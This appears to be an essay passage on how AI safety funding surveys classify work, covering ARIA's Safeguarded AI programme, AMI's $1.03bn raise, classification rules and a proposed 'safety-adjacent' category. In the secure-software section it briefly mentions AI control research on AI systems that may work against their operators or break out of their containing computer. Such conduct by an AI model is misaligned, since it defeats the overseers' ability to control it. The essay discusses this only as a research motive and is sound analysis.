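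Studies of safety funding use other criteria for what to count. *A genealogy of AI safety* includes ARIA among the government bodies whose safety funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. It also tracks about $268m of venture capital in safety start-ups, which it describes as "money that expects a return, not a grant". *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts from an estimate that philanthropists could spend $37bn to $100bn a year on all causes, broadly defined, and narrows it to what might reach "strict AI safety". ARIA's money comes from taxpayers, so that model would exclude it even if everyone agreed that the work was safety work.

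Grants also suggest how funders see these projects. Arb names Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, among the backers of both guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI. AMI's announced money came from investors, who didn't have to accept a safety argument to invest, though its work could still be safety research.

### ARIA's programme moves to another category

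In May 2026, Ammann still placed Safeguarded AI in an ARIA funding area called Mathematics for Safe AI. By September, ARIA listed the same £59m programme under Trust Everything, Everywhere. A reader comparing the two pages might conclude that ARIA had given up on AI safety.

The explanation is mostly administrative. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, told The Sociable that ARIA merged its 14 funding areas into seven in August. In *Opportunity spaces*, she writes that programme directors in different areas kept converging on the same technologies, and that ARIA now defines each area by the result it wants instead of by a technique. Every live programme continues as planned, and ARIA says that the change affected no active funding and that the remit of Mathematics for Safe AI "continues in full" in its new area.

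A survey that relied on ARIA's categories could therefore go wrong in either direction. If it looked for "safe AI" in the name of the funding area, it would drop £59m. If it counted everything in the new area, it would pick up Scaling Trust, a £49.8m programme on the funding page *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible*. It would also pick up eleven small projects from ARIA's *Opportunity seeds*, with up to £500,000 each to begin with. One of them is about hiding signatures in a genome, and another would let undersea robots derive a shared secret from the water between them. The total would come to

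$$59 + 49.8 + 11 \times 0.5 = £114.3\text{m},$$

nearly twice as much as before, although the reorganisation itself added nothing to AI safety research.

By the May thesis, the aim had already changed from a consensus on gatekeepers to societal resilience. Ammann's list of possible applications includes construction schedules, health records and clinical trials. A reliable records system would be useful to a hospital, but it would be odd to classify it with research on controlling superintelligence.

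Some of the old purpose remains. Ammann still wants certified controllers that contain neural networks, and hopes that working examples will change what people in AI safety and governance think is achievable. The thesis also leaves open whether frontier models will stay steerable until 2030. When ARIA announced the change of direction in November 2025, it said its conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged".

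Arb's survey covers the year to 30 November 2025, two days after that announcement, so it mostly describes the programme as it was before the change. The next edition will need to update the entry. Arb's exclusions would remove ARIA's £22m for cybersecurity, or 37% of the budget. The other £37m funds the toolkit and the earlier projects on physical systems. This work is much closer to the original programme, though a good part of it produces general tools.

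### The argument over secure software

A remark by Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the whole approach, supports excluding cybersecurity. On the forum LessWrong, Hatfield-Dodds agreed that better software security would be great and that AI might finally make it affordable, but wrote that "it's not really an AI safety agenda", later clarifying that it could be part of one. The original remark fits the complaint about switching domains, since verified software is one of the closed problems that make proofs look feasible.

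One reader accepted that security isn't directly a safety agenda, but thought it would help with AI control. Researchers in AI control look for ways to get useful work out of an AI system that may be working against its operators. Most of their methods fail if the system can break out of the computer that holds it.

Another reply argued that even if a company built a well-behaved AI powerful enough to help governments slow down a dangerous race, the original's good behaviour wouldn't save the plan if another state stole a copy and used it for the opposite purpose. The reader thought that the leading companies were nowhere near being able to stop a determined state from stealing their models. A third participant added that the argument still works without assuming that superintelligence would kill everybody.

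Both replies are convincing for software that contains AI agents or protects model weights, but much less so for software in general. ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects include both kinds, from containing AI agents to protecting Android devices. A verified phone may be harder for an escaped AI to hide on, as it is for any criminal, but if such an indirect benefit were enough, almost every improvement in computing could count as AI safety. It makes more sense to classify projects by what the software protects. Work on containing agents would then count as safety work and work on phones as cybersecurity, even if the same team uses the same proof assistant for both.

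### Four rules that disagree

A survey can define safety work by intention, as Arb's does, and include work by people trying to prevent harm from AI. It can define it by mechanism, and require a specific way the work would reduce that harm. It can define it by marginal effect, meaning the project's counterfactual impact on the risk, including side effects. Or it can judge the product, and consider only what the project has delivered.

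This is how the cases come out, with the agents that industry trains in learned world models added for comparison:

| Case | Intention | Mechanism | Marginal effect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | Yes | Yes: a gatekeeper blocks harmful actions | Good for narrow, audited models; doubtful for broad ones | A little: small certificates and checked plans |
| ARIA's cancelled award | Yes | Yes: certified agents with backup controllers | Small, according to ARIA's own decision | None |
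| ARIA's toolkit | Partly: the aim is now resilience | Yes for AI controllers and containment; indirect elsewhere | Probably good | Partly: general tools and some secure software |
| LeCun and AMI | Partly: safety is one of several aims | On paper: guardrail costs | Probably poor | No: world models without tested guardrails |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Yes: a Predictor forecasts harm | Uncertain, and potentially large either way | Not yet: proofs and proposals |
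| Dreamer and Genie | No | No | Small | No, though safety researchers reuse Dreamer |

Each rule for deciding what counts as safety work gives a different list. Judging by intention takes little work, because a surveyor only has to read a paper's introduction, but it is easy to exploit, because anyone can write an introduction that claims a safety goal. LeCun has called for AI that is "safe by design", and a lenient surveyor could count AMI because of that phrase alone. Judging by intention can also miss changes in the work. The people at ARIA may care about AI risk as much as they did in 2024, but the software they now pay for serves a wider purpose.

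The cancelled award shows that the rules can lead to opposite decisions. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* describes a secure facility that would contain frontier AI and use it to produce narrower applications with mathematical guarantees. This is a very explicit safety aim, but ARIA never funded the main team. The call therefore belongs in a survey of what people were trying to do in 2025, but not in a survey of what the field has achieved.

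Dreamer is the opposite case. Its developers wanted a more capable agent, and safety researchers later used their work in *VLM-SAFE* and other projects. Under a loose product rule, Dreamer would have a better claim than the award because it already exists. But using a car to test seat belts doesn't make the car safety equipment. A sensible product rule would consider what the product itself does for safety, and Dreamer does nothing for safety until someone adds a cost function or a shield.

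A funder should judge a grant by its marginal effect. ARIA applies a version of this rule to all its programmes, which are meant to seek capabilities "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". But the rule works badly for a survey. Work on automated proof could have counted in 2024, when it looked neglected, and dropped out by late 2026, after companies had taken it over. Nobody could compare one year's total with the next without revisiting every old entry. Surveyors who disagree about whether ChatGPT sped up AI by one week or sixteen are also unlikely to agree on LawZero's marginal effect.

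A survey does better to classify work by its safety mechanism, as long as it requires more than a plausible claim. Every robotics company could claim that better predictions help robots avoid people. The work itself should therefore include whatever turns a prediction into a safeguard, whether that is a limit on the model's errors, a certificate, a monitor or a tested guardrail. Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI would then count. So would ARIA's work on certified controllers and on containing AI agents, but not its work on construction schedules. On its public record, AMI would not count, but it could if it published a serious test of its guardrails.

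This rule would also treat two projects with identical code differently if only one of them funded the safeguard. That seems right to me for a survey, whose readers want to know how many people work on the safeguards. The rule is less useful to a funder, who might do more good by paying for a missing world model than for another certificate with no model to refer to.

### What happens to the funding total

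The choice of rule can change the apparent size of the field several times over. Arb doesn't collate funding figures, but a few published ones are enough for an example:

- Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder "by far" according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, offered $40m in a 2025 call for technical safety research, which Arb lists.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34m in 2025. By the estimate in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86% of this went to AI, or about $29m.
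- The bulletin lists $6m a year for Manifund and $3m for the Long-Term Future Fund.

Together these come to $78m, which is a partial total. The $40m is the amount the funder offered, which may differ from what it paid. Some money could also be counted twice if one of these funders gave to another.

ARIA's £59m covers the three and a half years from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. At $1.35 to the pound, the yearly amount is

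$$\frac{59 \times 1.35}{3.5} \approx \$23\text{m}.$$

AMI raised $1.03bn in one go. A survey could count it all in 2026 or spread it over, say, three years, at $343m a year:

| What the total includes | Yearly total | Share from ARIA and AMI |
|---|---|---|
| The four philanthropic funders | $78m | 0% |
| Plus ARIA's programme | $101m | 23% |
| Plus AMI, spread over three years | $444m | 82% |
| Plus AMI, all in the year it raised the money | $1,131m | 93% |

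Adding ARIA raises the total by 29%. Arb estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year, so including this one programme increases the total by more than a year of real growth would. Also adding AMI makes the field look more than four times as large, even in the more cautious version, without funding any more people to test guardrails.

The true base is certainly larger than $78m, because this sum leaves out Coefficient Giving's other grants, most governments and everyone who works on safety at an AI company. Grants can be a very poor guide to how much safety work companies do. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds only about $1m in grants for interpretability, the study of the inner workings of AI models, while Arb estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse engineering alone. That would be only $5,000 to $10,000 per person a year, so companies and universities must be paying most of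 these researchers.

Suppose the real base is five times as large, at $390m. ARIA then adds only 6%, so whether it counts as safety work hardly affects the total. AMI's funding, even spread over three years, still adds 83% to the base and ARIA combined. Misclassifying AMI would therefore be a serious error at any plausible size of the field.

Compromise formulas don't fix this. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* averages a minimum and a maximum to handle organisations that do several kinds of work. The minimum includes only organisations that clearly focus on a cause, and the maximum includes the whole budget of any organisation with that cause among its one or two areas. This is reasonable for a small charity that divides its time between AI and biosecurity. But if a surveyor listed "AI safety" as AMI's second area, the minimum would be zero and the maximum $1.03bn, so the average would count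 $515m as safety funding. That is $172m a year over three years, more than twice what the four philanthropic funders provide in the example.

Venture capital makes the problem worse. AMI's one round is nearly four times the $268m in *A genealogy of AI safety*. If a count includes start-ups based on how their founders describe their work, one generous description can add more money than all the other entries combined. A better count would include only what a company spends on the safeguard. AMI hasn't published that figure, so the safest entry for now is zero, with a note explaining why.

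How surveys classify research might affect funding decisions. AI safety gets less than 1% as much money each year as investors put into the leading AI companies, and advocates use comparisons like this to argue for more funding. Counting AMI as safety work would make the gap look much smaller. A philanthropist might then reasonably conclude that world models had plenty of safety money and turn down the few people who want to limit the models' errors.

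### Should "safety-adjacent" be a category?

If surveys had a separate category for safety-adjacent work, surveyors would not have to classify every project as either safety work or not. The category could include ARIA's verified phone software and general modelling tools that a gatekeeper might one day need. Readers could still see that the work exists and might help. If ARIA's cybersecurity money went into this category, about $8m a year would count as safety-adjacent and at most $14m as safety work. The total for safety work in the example would then be at most $92m.

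Almost any work on world models could be called "safety-adjacent", including AMI's work, Nvidia's simulators and Genie 4, because it is related to safety and might help it. A company could use the label in job adverts to attract people who would hesitate to join an ordinary robotics start-up. The label would sound modest enough that few people would challenge it, so it may shield capability work from criticism better than an outright claim to be doing safety research. This is a milder form of what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

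The category therefore needs an entry condition. A project could be required to name a particular safeguard that needs its output, who is building that safeguard, and when the two will be tested together. ARIA could do this for its modelling language, because it also funds teams that work on certificates. AMI would have to point to a guardrail project. If the date passes without a test, the surveyor can move the entry to capability research. Some honest projects will miss their dates, but a surveyor can easily move them back later.

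The opposite danger is that useful work loses its funding. If a foundation can only support "strict" AI safety, a project reclassified out of that category may lose its whole grant. This would hurt long-term theory most. Arb tries to include early research but admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", things that people can already write papers about. The learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents and what it means for them to be aligned, has about three full-time researchers by Arb's estimate. ARIA was one of its funders, and that project has now closed. The agenda counts as safety work if judged by its intention, but a surveyor who required a finished safeguard would leave it out.

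A few years ago, Bengio's Predictor was a set of ideas about training networks to represent many theories at once. A strict rule requiring a product would have excluded it then, when a small grant could have made the most difference. The requirements for counting as safety work should therefore be lighter for theory. Mathematicians can explain which obstacle to a safeguard their work would remove, even if they can't promise a date for a robot trial.

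Funders could also set aside a fixed share of their budget for safety-adjacent work, so that it doesn't compete directly with projects whose benefits are easier to see. Ten per cent of the $78m would be $7.8m a year, enough to pay 39 researchers $200,000 each in a field that has three people. The $7.8m would also be less than 1% of what AMI raised, so a company on that scale would gain very little from the label and could raise money elsewhere.
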